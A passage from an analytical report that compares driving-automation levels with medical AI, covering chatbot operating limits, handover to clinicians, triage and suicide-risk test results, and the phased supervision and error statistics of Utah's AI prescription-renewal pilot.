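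The two readings lead to different recommendations only if a clinician must review everything or nothing. In the 2026 analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when they handled different parts of a task, although this was a correlation that other features of those studies may explain. A hospital using the drafting tool might send routine appointment messages without prior review and audit them later, while a clinician still reviews messages about medication changes before they go out. The clinician would then have more time for each draft she reviewed, and those would be the drafts in which an error could do the most harm.

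## Operating limits and handing over to a human

A clinic that sends a chatbot's messages without review needs another way to keep the chatbot away from cases it cannot handle. Driving automation relies on operating limits and a fallback, and chatbots can have both. But while a car can usually detect that it has left a mapped road and stop, a chatbot may fail to detect that a conversation has become dangerous, and ending the conversation may add to the danger.

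### Limits for a conversation

Suppose the developer of the symptom chatbot sets four limits, all of which have to hold at once.

| | Inside the limits | How the chatbot could miss an exit |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 18 to 64 | A father describes his daughter's fever and never gives her age |
| Language | English or Spanish, the languages the developer tested | A user with little English writes "tired" for a tight chest |
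| Complaints | Sore throat, cough, rash, back pain | A conversation about a rash turns to a new medicine and swollen lips |
| Severity | No warning signs, such as confusion or trouble breathing | A user with a cough doesn't mention that he can no longer finish a sentence |

These are operating limits in J3016's sense, because the developer can write them down and design the chatbot around them. The hard part is noticing when the chatbot is outside them. A car can use its cameras and maps to detect a faded lane line or the edge of the permitted area without help from the passenger, but a chatbot has to rely mostly on what the user reports.

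The user also chooses the topic, since a chat window accepts any text, whereas a robotaxi company can refuse a trip that starts outside its area. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool for health questions, in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) expected people to bring it emergencies whatever its designers intended.

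The severity limit is circular because the chatbot has to judge how serious a complaint is to determine whether it is allowed to assess that complaint. A developer can partly avoid this by opening every conversation with fixed questions about warning signs and ending the assessment if the user answers yes to any of them. These questions catch dangers the user knows about at the start, but not ones that emerge later.

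Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses*, measured how well chatbots cope when danger emerges gradually. They wrote eight conversations in which a user's five messages move from vague distress to acute suicide risk, and experts fixed the latest point at which a reply had to direct the user to real-world help. In July and August 2026 the researchers entered the messages into ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese chatbot Doubao in three ways:

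- one at a time in an ordinary conversation, where the chatbots intervened in time in 12 of 24 cases
- each message alone in a new conversation, where they did so in 10 of 24
- all the messages so far in one new prompt, with an instruction to consider them together, where they did so in 21 of 24

The chatbots did hardly better in an ordinary conversation than when they had no access to the earlier messages. Conversation doesn't inherently cause the problem, because ChatGPT did no worse in the ordinary conversation than with the combined prompt, although Doubao did far worse. The figures are rough because the study used only eight scenarios. It also can't show which feature of the combined prompt helped, because the prompt differed from the ordinary conversation in several ways at once.

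A developer could still try to fix this with a second program that rereads the whole conversation after every message. SAE International likewise expects a driving system at Level 3 or above to monitor its own performance, because no human is doing so. The second program might not raise many more false alarms. In four further conversations where the user was very distressed but not suicidal, the combined prompt produced an unnecessary top-level crisis response in 7 of 60 replies, compared with 6 of 60 in ordinary conversation.

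### Answering only when the risk is low

Limits on age and topic are coarse, since a chatbot may handle one question about a cough well and the next one badly. A chatbot can also estimate, case by case, the chance that its answer is wrong and pass the question to a human if that chance is too high. Ye and colleagues recommend this for medicine and illustrate it with two hypothetical systems. One accepts 20% of its tasks and gets 99% of those right, while the other accepts 80% and gets 80% of those right. The table applies their percentages to 1,000 questions and assumes a human needs five minutes for each question passed on.

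| | Cautious system | Broad system |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 200 | 800 |
| Wrong answers | 2 | 160 |
| Questions passed to humans | 800 | 200 |
| Human time | about 67 hours | about 17 hours |

Ye and colleagues prefer the cautious system. It makes clear which questions need a human, whereas nobody can tell which 160 of the broad system's 800 answers are wrong.

Which system is better depends on how bad errors are compared with referrals. Let *W* be the average harm of a wrong answer and *D* the average burden of a referral, including the patient's wait. The broad system makes 158 more errors and 600 fewer referrals, so the cautious system is better if 158*W* is greater than 600*D*, that is, if a wrong answer is more than about 3.8 times as bad as a referral. Wrongly telling a patient that chest pain can wait is easily that bad, but a poor recommendation of cough sweets may not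 be. Humans make mistakes too, but the cautious system still produces fewer total errors unless they get more than about 26% of the referred questions wrong (158 ÷ 600).

By the same reasoning, the chatbot should answer a single question only if *p* × *W* is less than *D*, where *p* is its probability of error, *W* is how bad a wrong answer is, and *D* is how bad a referral is. If a wrong answer is 50 times as bad as a referral, the chatbot should answer only when its chance of error is below 2%.

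The rule is only as good as the estimate of *p*. In the research Ye and colleagues survey, the probabilities a language model assigns to its own words are only weakly related to whether a medical answer is correct. Generating several answers and checking whether they agree in meaning works better, but it takes more computing and its reliability varies by subject. A system can also have a low overall error rate but a high one on a particular topic. If 10 of the cautious system's 200 answers were about chest pain and included both of its errors, it would be wrong about chest pain 20% of the time. Ye and colleagues therefore want developers to report accuracy separately for different groups of cases, along with the share of cases the system accepts.

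The arithmetic also assumes that a human is there to receive the other 800 questions.

### Who takes over at three in the morning

The fallback-ready user of a Level 3 car must be qualified and receptive, and is usually already in the driver's seat. A public chatbot at night has three candidates for this role, but none is as conveniently placed.

Of the people who could take over from a chatbot, only a clinician employed by the developer matches J3016's fallback-ready user. The clinician would be qualified, and would be available at night if the developer pays for cover. The user is present and may be receptive, but usually has no medical training and may be unable to take charge if confused or suicidal. Emergency services and crisis lines have trained staff, but they don't know what the user has told the chatbot and haven't agreed to stand by for any one company's product.

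England's NHS 111 online symptom checker can refer patients to staff. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* compared it with ChatGPT and Gemini on a small set of written cases, five of them emergencies. Both chatbots sent all five emergency patients to an emergency department. NHS 111 missed one, a sudden form of glaucoma, but directed the patient to a call with a nurse, who could have corrected the mistake if the call took place soon enough.

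Night cover is expensive because handovers don't arrive evenly. Suppose a chatbot holds 10,000 conversations in an eight-hour night and hands over 2% of them to a clinician. If each of those 200 conversations takes a clinician ten minutes, together they would fill slightly more than four clinicians' shifts. Five clinicians would be busy for over 80% of the night, and patients would still queue whenever several handovers came at once. A chatbot that handed over 80% of its conversations, like Ye and colleagues' cautious system, would need at least 167 clinicians.

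The wait for a human matters as much as the staffing. In one of J3016's examples, a Level 3 car's radar sensor fails, and the car slows down for several seconds while the human gets ready. In Eriksson and Stanton's 2017 simulator study, drivers took about 2 to 26 seconds to resume control when nothing was urgent. A system that allowed only for the average driver would give up control before many drivers were ready. In a 2013 study by Gold and colleagues, drivers given five seconds' warning of an obstacle reacted faster than those given seven, but generally drove worse.

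A clinician who joins a conversation after 40 messages will need several minutes to read them before she can take over. Most conversations can wait that long, which is an advantage over driving, provided the chatbot does something safe in the meantime. A short summary would save her time, but if the same software writes it, it could leave out whatever the software missed during the conversation.

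The developer also has to plan for a clinician who doesn't respond. If a driver keeps ignoring the request to take over, some Level 3 cars stop in their lane as a last resort. A chatbot could similarly give the user an emergency number if no clinician had replied within, say, two minutes. Better still, a therapy chatbot could confirm that a clinician was signed in and answering before it began a session, which would make the clinician's availability one of its operating limits. SAE International considers monitoring of the human most useful at Levels 2 and 3, where the system depends on that person.

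### Level 3 cars on the market

Three carmakers have recently pulled back from Level 3. BMW charged €6,000 for its version, which let drivers turn to other activities at up to 60 km/h on motorways with separated lanes. heise online's *Autonomous Driving* reports that BMW blamed limited customer benefit and a lack of demand for its decision to drop the option from the 7 Series facelift in April 2026. Mercedes-Benz told WardsAuto that the new S-Class would instead have a "Level 2++" system in the United States, which requires the driver to keep supervising. Stellantis shelved its programme in 2025, according to S&P Global (2026).

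Other companies are still entering the market. General Motors will introduce an eyes-off system on the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ (Walford, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*, 2026). Volkswagen began testing a Level 3 car in the Chinese city of Hefei and aims to deliver cars in 2027 (Lambert, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*, 2026). Mercedes is developing a later Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph.

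The withdrawals are weak evidence about whether people can take over safely, because the manufacturers gave commercial reasons for them. In *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026), TechInsights suspects there were other reasons too and says BMW had "managed rather than solved" the handover problem, but this is an opinion rather than a finding.

electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) gives commercial reasons for dropping the technology, which was expensive and usable in only a few situations. Tight limits make handovers rarer and easier to manage, but they also leave customers with a product they can seldom use. A symptom chatbot that accepted four complaints from adults under 65, and only while a clinician was on duty, could have the same problem. Its users might turn to a general-purpose chatbot with no such limits.

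### Guidance on demand

Guided internet therapy sometimes provides a human guide only when the patient asks. Like remote assistance for driverless cars, this lets one person serve many users, because most of them need no help at any given moment.

The two arrangements differ in where the request for help comes from. In one of SAE International's examples, a car meets unexpected roadworks, signals that it cannot proceed and receives a new path. A patient has to recognise the need for help before requesting it, and one who has lost hope may be the least likely to do that. The help also differs in who or what receives it. A remote assistant gives the car missing information, while a guide encourages the patient or explains an exercise and may leave the software unchanged.

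The evidence on guidance is mostly about how much patients improve. Schuster and colleagues note that unguided programmes have sometimes had poorer results than face-to-face therapy, although recent work suggests that the gap between guided and unguided programmes is less clear-cut for some disorders, especially in the long term. They still expect programmes with a human therapist to do better on average for the foreseeable future. These averages can hide the few patients in crisis who never ask for help.

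A therapy chatbot could let the patient ask for a human guide at any time and could also request one on the patient's behalf, as software does at Schuster and colleagues' Level 4. It would still need something safe to do until the guide arrived.

### The safe state of a conversation

For a car, the minimal risk condition is a stable stop. The agent that renews prescriptions can often stop safely too, by declining the request and leaving it for a pharmacist. A patient with two weeks of tablets left comes to no harm, but the same refusal could be dangerous for someone who takes their last dose of an epilepsy drug tonight. The agent would therefore need to pass on the date the supply runs out, and someone would have to act before then.

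Stopping the conversation is much worse for a suicidal user of the therapy chatbot, who may have nobody else to talk to. Grabb, Lamparth and Vasan point out in *Risks from Language Models for Automated Mental Healthcare* (2024) that a company might want its system to refuse to discuss suicide at all, partly to reduce its legal risk, while a patient might want to talk about suicidal thoughts to manage them. They also ask, without answering, whether discouraging suicide in conversation is enough, or whether people will expect the software to message emergency contacts, send an ambulance and prepare the documents for involuntary hospitalisation.

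| Response | When it may be safe | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse and stop | Nothing is urgent and the user has somewhere else to go | Leaves a person in danger alone |
| Refer to a doctor, crisis line or emergency department | The user is able and willing to go or call | The user does neither |
| Stay in the conversation until help arrives | Someone is already on the way | The user treats the chatbot as a substitute for help |
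| Summon help directly | The danger is immediate and the location is known | False alarms, and users who learn to hide what they feel |

Referral is the easiest of these to build, but it depends entirely on the user following it. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, includes a study in which 53% of the patients the software rated as emergencies had no emergency department visit within the next 48 hours. Some of them may not have needed a visit or may have found care elsewhere, so the figure doesn't measure harm, but it does show that a referral doesn't guarantee a visit.

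Summoning help avoids that problem, but many of the call-outs could be mistaken. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involves immediate danger, and the software detects 90% of those but also raises a false alarm in 1% of the others. In 100,000 conversations it would send help to 90 people in danger and 999 who were not, so about 92% of the call-outs would be mistaken. A clinician who checked each alarm first could prevent most of these mistakes, but one would have to be on duty whenever an alarm was raised, including at night.

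In practice a chatbot would have to combine responses. Liu and colleagues counted it as a major safety error for a chatbot to end a crisis conversation abruptly without offering a safe alternative, or to present further conversation with itself as adequate care. Their standard for the most urgent cases was immediate crisis or emergency support and advice not to stay alone. A rough counterpart in J3016 is "limp-home mode", in which a car performing the fallback limits its speed and manoeuvres. A therapy chatbot in this mode would drop its therapeutic exercises, ask whether the user was safe at that moment, help them reach another person and stay until they had done so.

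Driverless cars and therapy chatbots differ in whether they can get a user to safety without human help. The driverless car described in SAE International's J3016 summons help only after it has parked, when its passengers are already out of traffic. A suicidal user is not safe until another person is with them or talking to them, and software cannot make that happen alone. By J3016's logic, a therapy chatbot that accepts users at risk of suicide is therefore at Level 3 at most, regardless of how well it converses, and needs a human standing by.

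### Tests with medical emergencies

All of these safe states depend on recognising an emergency. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and sex. The chatbot had to choose one of four answers, from monitoring the problem at home to going to an emergency department immediately. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), it recommended an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours instead.

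That figure rests on very few cases. The 64 responses came from four descriptions of two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. ChatGPT Health made no such errors in a further 128 responses about stroke, meningitis, severe allergic reactions and a tear in the aorta. It seems to have recognised textbook emergencies but not patients likely to get worse. In one asthma case, it mentioned rising carbon dioxide as an early sign of failing breathing, but played this down because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

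The test also forbade clarifying questions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the basic versions of the same four emergency descriptions to six other models in different formats. The models' recommendations were not urgent enough in 17% of responses to the original prompt, 21% when the case was in a patient's own style and the model had to answer with a letter, and 50% when it could answer freely. All the free-text errors were advice to see a doctor the same day, which had no separate place on the four-point scale.

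Format could also have the opposite effect. For another asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency department in 25 attempts when it had to pick a letter, but recommended emergency care in all 25 when it answered in its own words. Fraile Navarro and colleagues showed that 52% is not a general measure of how often chatbots miss emergencies. They didn't test ChatGPT Health, so they haven't shown that its results were wrong.

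In the same study, 60% of the free-text answers made the urgency depend on something the patient was to check or report. A good chatbot should ask about such things. But if the patient closes the window after reading "Go to hospital if your breathing gets worse", they have to detect the emergency alone. A test with single messages can't measure how often that happens.

Newer models still differ considerably. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested models on questions about breathing problems. The advice was not urgent enough in 4 of 50 high-risk cases for ChatGPT-5.5, 8 of 50 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 of 50 for Grok 4.1. The systematic review found a similar range for AI triage tools in primary care, with between 2% and 17.2% of assessments not urgent enough, though the studies defined this differently. No study attributed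 a serious adverse event to the software, which is reassuring but not conclusive, since such events are rare and easy to miss once a patient has left the website.

### Tests with suicide risk

ChatGPT Health has a crisis banner that directs users to a suicide helpline. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that it appeared for only 4 of 14 descriptions of people with suicidal thoughts. For one patient who had a specific method in mind, it appeared in all 16 versions of his case that contained only symptoms and history, but in none of those that added normal laboratory results, which have no bearing on the danger. The banner also appeared more reliably for a person who had not thought of a method than for people who had. A clinic could not treat such a banner as a fallback, because neither the clinic nor the user could predict when it would appear.

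Chatbots generally handle explicit statements better than hints. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 2,046 messages that suggested a mental health crisis. Several models responded reliably when users stated the danger openly, but all five handled indirect or ambiguous signals poorly. GPT-5 nano, a small model, rarely gave harmful responses, while GPT-4o mini and Grok 4 Fast did so much more often. A developer therefore can't infer safety from a model's size or popularity.

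The way a product connects to a model also matters. Companies that build therapy chatbots often use a large developer's model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send text to the model directly. In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked five models 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each, through both the API and the consumer website. For the questions that clinicians considered most dangerous to answer, the models gave direct answers in 24.8% of API responses and 4.6% of website responses.

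A start-up therefore cannot assume that its therapy chatbot has the protections its staff saw when they tried the same model on the developer's website. Cantor and colleagues sent the questions without the instructions a product would normally add, and expect real products to fall between the two figures. Some products have done badly even at the basic step of referring users to help. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review of 11 studies, cites a test by Pichowicz and colleagues in which 48% of commercial chatbot apps never directed suicidal users to emergency services.

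These tests score what a chatbot writes, but a handover also requires a person to respond. Before relying on a handover, a hospital could stage a crisis at three in the morning, with an actor as the patient, and time how long a clinician takes to join the conversation.

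## Reducing supervision step by step in Utah's prescription pilot

The prescription agent has a real counterpart in Utah, where the start-up Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. The pilot tests whether evidence gathered under close supervision can justify reducing that supervision. The state plans to do this in three stages: a physician first approves each renewal, then reviews each one after it has gone out, and finally audits a sample.

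### The waiver and the drug list

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and let it suspend particular rules for a limited time, so that companies could test AI products while the state monitored them. The office's contract with Doctronic, published as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), is final despite its title. The last party signed it on 24 October 2025, and its term was twelve months. Doctronic's service went live in December, according to Deseret News (2026).

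The contract allows Doctronic's software to authorise prescription renewals for Utah residents, an act that would otherwise count as practising without a licence. The state's Division of Professional Licensing agrees not to act against the company for this, or against a clinician whose only part in a renewal is to be its named prescriber. A doctor's name can therefore appear on a prescription for someone she has never dealt with.

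The waiver doesn't change federal law, and patients can still sue. The question of whether the software is a medical device under US law has not held up the pilot. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

The agent's operating limits are mostly a list of drugs. The original list has 192 entries, from vitamins and hay fever tablets to antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. It excludes controlled substances and injections. The agent may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but may not start a drug or change a dose.

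In a memo of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) adds that the list excludes drugs requiring routine laboratory monitoring. This is hard to reconcile with the inclusion of metformin and several statins, because in the same memo the office names kidney tests as relevant to metformin and liver tests as relevant to statins.

### From pill bottle to pharmacy

A renewal goes through five steps:

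1. The patient opens an account and proves their identity through an outside verification company.
2. They upload a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose and matches the name.
3. The software checks Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed prescriptions. If it finds a newer prescription with, for example, a different dose, it passes the case to a physician.
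4. It asks how the patient takes the drug, what it is for, whether it works, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, symptoms and recent changes in health, including any laboratory tests that are due.
5. It applies clinical guidelines, then either sends the renewal to the patient's chosen pharmacy or refers the case to a physician licensed in Utah.

The software must refer cases that fall outside the guidelines, are clinically complex or contain conflicting information. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician at any point, and the contract requires Doctronic to tell pharmacists that an AI produced the renewal. But if the software cannot read a patient's bottle, the patient gets only an email address for technical support, which is a poor fallback for someone about to run out of tablets.

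The software still depends on patients for most of its information. Surescripts shows which drugs a pharmacy dispensed, but not what a doctor has decided since. If a doctor stopped a blood pressure drug last week because of new kidney disease, the old prescription may still look active, and the patient may not mention the diagnosis. The doctor who first prescribed the drug may not catch the mistake either, because Doctronic leaves it to patients to tell that doctor about a renewal, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026).

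### Three phases of review

| Phase | Patients covered | Physician review | Measures added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy | Share of requests approved, agreement with physicians, technical success |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, after the prescription has gone out | How often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterwards | Patient satisfaction, time taken to renew |

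Some press accounts of these numbers don't match the contract. Some early reports put the figure at 250 for each class of drug, but the contract specifies the first 250 patients in all. The drug list has nine classes, so a separate quota for each would have meant 2,250 cases. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes Phase 2 as a check on 10% of cases, but under the contract physicians review every case in that phase, and sampling begins only in Phase 3. The office's director can amend the plan in writing, so the numbers could still change.

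Phase 1 uses prior review, and Phases 2 and 3 use later audit. All three use takeover on request for the cases the software refers. A quick audit can still prevent some harm, since a patient with a 90-day supply has most of the tablets left after a week. The contract doesn't set a deadline for the Phase 2 reviews, although state officials have since said the reviews must take place soon after the prescription is issued.

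### What Utah has published

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy posted an update after about three months on its web page for the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the risk of each disagreement between the software and a physician, and none was above "minor-to-moderate". Outside security testers found potential vulnerabilities under adversarial use, but the state judged that the pilot's guardrails make harm to typical users unlikely. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

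Fuller figures followed in May. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that, over five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the rest. They thought 69% of the referrals were appropriate and 31% overcautious. Out of 100 requests, that makes roughly:

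| | Software recommends renewal | Software refers the case |
|---|---|---|
| Physician would renew | 66 | 9 |
| Physician would hold or investigate | 6 | 19 |

The software and the first physician therefore agreed on about 85 of 100 requests. A program that approved everything would have agreed with the physicians on about 74 or 75. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.61. This assumes that physicians would have renewed in every case they called overcautious. The software clearly does more than approve every request, but the comparison makes the 91% figure less impressive.

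Fierce Healthcare also reports a higher figure of 97%, the share of recommended renewals that at least one of two physicians found appropriate. The second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could only raise the figure. If second physicians had also reviewed the renewals that the first approved, and had questioned 5% of them, both physicians would have approved only about 86% of all recommended renewals.

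The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians and the sample was small. The state has since started an independent evaluation. Utah officials report in *Healthcare AI*, their slides for the medical board, that clinicians agree with the software as often as they agree with each other. The published figures can't confirm this, because the second physicians saw only disputed cases.

The slides also list changes to the pilot, most of which the May memo had proposed. The pilot now covers one fewer drug, and the memo had recommended removing flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms. The memo had also proposed that patients on certain blood thinners answer questions about bleeding and planned surgery before each refill, with any "yes" going to a physician. These patients would start with a 30-day supply and see a physician at about day 90. The slides mention clearer procedures for certain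 drugs but give no details.

The office found it harder to decide on a rule for access to medical records. It considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's record or arrange a free video appointment. It instead recommended requiring Doctronic only to offer both on the first or second visit, and to note the patient's reason for declining. The state preferred this partly because many of the people the pilot might help have no regular doctor and so no accessible record.

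In August, about seven months after the public launch, the pilot was still in Phase 1. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) still listed it among the state's pilots on 9 October. The contract's first term ended on 24 October and could be extended once, for up to a year, if Doctronic asked and the state agreed.

### What the thresholds can detect

Suppose the physicians find no harmful errors in 250 cases. If the true rate of harmful errors is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1.2%. The result therefore rules out higher rates with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. At 10,000 renewals, a rate of 1.2% would mean about 120 harmful errors.

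The real limit is probably higher. If the software recommends renewal in 72% of cases, 250 requests contain only about 180 renewals, and finding no errors in 180 renewals is compatible with an error rate of up to 1.7%. Reviewers also miss errors. In the experiment by Biro and colleagues, doctors caught about a third of the faulty drafts. If Doctronic's reviewers did no better, finding no errors in 250 renewals would be compatible with an error rate of about 3.6%. Several renewals for the same patient also provide less evidence than the same number for different patients, and Doctronic says many people come back for a second or third drug.

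A low overall error rate can also hide frequent errors with a dangerous drug. Five of the 192 entries are in the class of blood thinners and related drugs. If requests were spread evenly over the list, only six or seven of 250 cases would involve that class. Seven renewals without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to 35%. A quota for each class would have dealt with this but made the first phase much longer.

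Phase 2 adds many more cases. If none of the 1,250 cases in the first two phases had a harmful error, the ceiling on the harmful error rate would fall to about 0.24%.

Phase 3 is instead meant to detect problems that appear later. Suppose 10 harmful errors occur among 10,000 renewals. Each error has a 90% chance of being left out of a 10% random sample, so the chance of missing all 10 is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The last row of the table assumes that 500 of the renewals are for risky drugs and that these account for 8 of the 10 errors.

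| Which of the 10,000 renewals physicians audit | Chance of missing all 10 errors, if reviewers are perfect | Chance if reviewers spot a third of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Random 5% | 60% | 85% |
| Random 10% | 35% | 71% |
| Random 20% | 11% | 50% |
| All 500 risky renewals and 500 others | 0% | 4% |

The approach in the last row requires 1,000 reviews, the same as the random 10% sample. Reviewers still need a random sample to estimate the overall error rate and to find dangers nobody expected, but they should spend most of their effort on cases where an error would do the most harm.

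The contract also provides for a quarterly analysis of escalated cases. This would show where the software was too cautious and might expose gaps in the referral process, but it would miss dangerous cases that the software failed to recognise, because those would not have been escalated. Reports from patients and pharmacists would help to find those cases, as would checking hospital admissions after renewals, if the state could link the records.

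### Access and safety

Supporters point first to the harm patients suffer when they go without medicine. The office's memo cites estimates that about 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take medicines as prescribed, and that 22.1% of adults in Utah lack a primary care provider. A new patient may wait weeks or months for an appointment, while the software could handle a request in minutes. Margaret Busse, who heads Utah's commerce department, told Fortune (2026) that she hoped the trial would show where AI could responsibly lower costs and widen access in low-risk parts of medicine.

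Supporters' best argument is that ordinary renewals are not very thorough either. Covering clinicians often approve requests from a queue without much individual review. In an emergency, a Utah pharmacist can already dispense up to 30 days' supply, or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's authorisation. It would be odd to demand full medical records from the software while accepting less from clinicians and pharmacists. Supporters add that a phased trial can produce evidence that no one can get by arguing about an untried system.

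The office concedes that the comparison is incomplete. A pharmacist meets the patient and may know them, and an emergency doctor can examine them. It also accepts that a patient's history matters most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers. The figure of 125,000 deaths includes people who cannot afford their medicine or choose not to take it. Doctronic's co-chief executive, Matt Pavelle, told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from friction in getting a prescription.

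The contract also doesn't provide for a comparison group. Without one, Utah could count how many people renewed prescriptions through Doctronic but couldn't tell how many of them would otherwise have missed their medicine. That would make it difficult to weigh even a well-measured error rate against the pilot's benefit.

In an April letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The signatories argued that each refill is a clinical decision, because a doctor may need to adjust the dose, look for side effects or notice that the drug no longer works. Without that assessment, they argued, patients could stay on outdated treatment for years. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live.

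The state refused to suspend the pilot, replying in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician was still checking every renewal. This is a good answer to the demand for immediate suspension, but it doesn't address the board's objection to renewals without a doctor, since the later phases are meant to end those checks. The office has since set up a joint working group with the board.

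The American College of Physicians (2026) objected that agreement between software and reviewers does not by itself show that the software is safe without supervision. The college wants independent, peer-reviewed evidence that also covers missed problems, wrong denials and unequal effects on disadvantaged patients. It also worries that reviewers trust the software too much, which could itself produce a high agreement rate.

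Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, supported suspension and warned that busy doctors may end up rubber-stamping. It also criticised the use of company-written studies from other settings. Doctronic's application cites such a study, co-written by company founders, of 500 urgent-care visits in which the software's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Choosing a treatment for a new complaint is different from deciding whether a patient should stay on a drug for another three months.

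### Promotion by evidence

Under J3016, a driving system's level depends on what it is designed to do. By that logic, Doctronic's agent has had the same level since its first day, and the physicians in Phase 1 are like test drivers. Utah's phases instead describe what the state permits, so the same software can move from one phase to the next without a design change.

Reducing supervision on the basis of evidence requires a clear standard, but Doctronic's contract lists what to measure without specifying what result would be good enough. State officials say only that the company must demonstrate consistent safety. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) reports that in October the state authorised Nolla Health to let AI issue first prescriptions for acne. This later pilot has more definite requirements. Two physicians independently approve each of the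 first 100 patients' prescriptions. For up to 500 patients after that, a physician reviews every case at least weekly. Review then drops to a 10% sample each month, plus every case with an escalation or a side effect. Each reduction in supervision requires 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

Setting thresholds in advance makes it harder to change the criteria later, but the thresholds need careful definition. Doctronic's software would fail a 95% threshold if only the first physician's opinion counted (91%), but pass if either physician's approval was enough (97%). Small samples are also a problem, since the true rate of serious events could be as high as about 3% even if none occurred among 100 patients, although acne treatment is less dangerous than many of the drugs on Doctronic's list.

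Evidence also goes out of date when the software changes. Doctronic's other co-chief executive, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the cases it had been overcautious about. Those are borderline cases, so a version that approved them might make more errors than the version the physicians had checked. Pavelle also hopes to add drugs, possibly including injections. The contract lets the state cancel the pilot at any time but, unlike the Soei proposal for coding agents, has no rule that returns the software to an earlier phase after an update or a run of errors.

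Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, calls a related danger "scope creep". Once an organisation has accepted an AI system, the vendor may be able to change it considerably without the scrutiny it first received. Utah's programme is growing. The Utah Department of Commerce describes a second renewal pilot, run by Legion Health, for some psychiatric drugs. The system refers patients to a human if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania or pregnancy. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that the three pilots approved in October cover the acne prescriptions, further prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy. The state has about 40 new proposals to evaluate. Having more pilots leaves officials less time to examine each one, though it doesn't show that any has been promoted too early.

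### Licensing software as a clinician

So far each company has negotiated its own terms. Physicians review Doctronic's first 250 patients, Legion's first 250 requests and Nolla's first 100 patients. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania's medical school, has argued in Health Affairs for licensing clinical AI under common standards for when it is ready to practise. TechTarget reports that he compares this to the standardisation of medical training, which protected patients from unproven practitioners.

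Utah is considering a version of the idea, outlined in its slides, in which the FDA evaluates the software's training, the state monitors a "digital residency", and the Division of Professional Licensing enforces standards from then on. The three alternatives are to keep AI under a physician's oversight, to require structured clinical trials, or to regulate the software throughout its life by watching for adverse outcomes, bias and declining performance. Officials describe all four options as hypotheses and have asked the medical board to help evaluate them.

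The residency comparison fits the phases well because a new doctor also starts under close supervision and gains independence as supervisors see more of her work. A licence would give patients somewhere to complain and give the state a way to impose penalties without a lawsuit. It would also make companies' results easier to compare.

But licensing doctors relies on facts about people that don't hold for software. When a doctor passes an exam in one area of medicine, that is some evidence of general competence, and doctors also know when to ask for help. Software can do well on blood pressure drugs and badly on steroids, so its licence would have to specify operating limits. Unlike a doctor, software can also change overnight, because an update could make it in effect a different practitioner. A flaw in it would affect everyone who uses it, not just one doctor's patients. An AI licence would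 therefore need to cover a particular version, and regulators would have to retest the software after major changes. This would be much like the alternative of regulating software throughout its life, with a professional board in charge of discipline.

Someone also has to hold the licence. Suspending software takes it out of use but can't punish it, so the penalty would have to fall on the company.

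### Who is liable at each tier

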